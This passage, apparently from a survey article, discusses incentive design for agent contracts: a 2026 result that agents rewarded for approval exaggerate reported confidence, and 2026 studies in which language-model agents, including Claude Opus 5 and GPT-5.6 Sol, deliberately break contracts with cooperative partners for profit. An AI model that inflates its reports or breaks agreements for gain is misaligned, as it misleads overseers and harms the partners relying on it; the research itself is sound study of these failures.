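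Reports are least reliable when they come from an agent that gains from the decision. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study agents that must report their confidence before acting and are approved to act only if the confidence they report is high enough. They prove that when agents lose points for inaccurate reports but gain from approval, an agent will exaggerate whenever approval is worth more to it than the points it would lose.

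Suppose approval requires a reported confidence of 0.6 and is worth 1 to the agent. The agent expects to lose w × (r − p)² for reporting r when it believes p, where w sets how heavily the contract punishes inaccuracy. An agent that believes 0.3 will exaggerate unless w is above about 11, and one that believes 0.5 will do so unless w is above 100. No fixed w stops every exaggeration, because an agent just below the threshold needs to exaggerate only slightly. The remaining lies do less harm, since the joint investment is worth −1 to each agent at 0.5, compared with −3 at 0.3.

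Small exaggerations are also hard to detect. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the exaggeration, so halving the exaggeration requires about four times as many observations. One remedy they identify is to separate the roles, which in a contract could mean taking the report from someone who gains nothing from approval. This would not prevent sincere mistakes, because an inspector who wrongly believes the figure is 0.9 will still report 0.9.

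### Tests with language-model agents

No published test appears to have given language-model agents, or agents trained by reinforcement learning, an exit penalty and then let them discover that their deal was bad. Sandholm and Lesser's results are theorems about rational agents, and the chef and waiter were planning programs that already knew how their own surroundings worked. Several studies from 2026 test parts of these designs.

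The closest thing to an exit penalty is a task in *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in language-model agents. Two agents each put down a deposit of 2, then choose whether to cooperate or break the contract. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If only one breaks the contract, it gets 5 minus its deposit, which is also 3, and the other gets 2. If both break it, each gets 1. So the deposit is just large enough to cancel the gain from cheating a partner who cooperates. But the value of cooperating is known and never changes, so the task tests whether a deposit deters cheating, not whether agents leave for good reasons.

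*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) had language models negotiate their own contracts, ranging from formal rules to ordinary language, in a bargaining task. The models did poorly when their positions were unequal, which is also when one side is more likely to need protection from the terms.

Agents that can renegotiate a contract may lose the protection it gave them. An option contract gives one party the right to choose whether to go through with a trade, which in theory can protect a party that has to invest first. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an option contract did not protect language-model agents when they could renegotiate it, and that their investment was closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people's had been. Designers therefore can't assume that language models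 will show the restraint that sometimes makes such contracts work between people.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested whether models acting as customers and suppliers keep ordinary-language contracts that allow for things going wrong. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than a cooperative benchmark program by breaking their contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. Models continued to break contracts when the researchers added more contingencies and when they raised the chance that a party could meet the terms from 55% to 95%.

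The difficulty of the terms therefore doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis, done with a language model's help, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' as deliberate. More flexible terms can help an agent that would otherwise fail by mistake, but an agent that breaks its contract for profit will probably stop only if it has to pay to leave.
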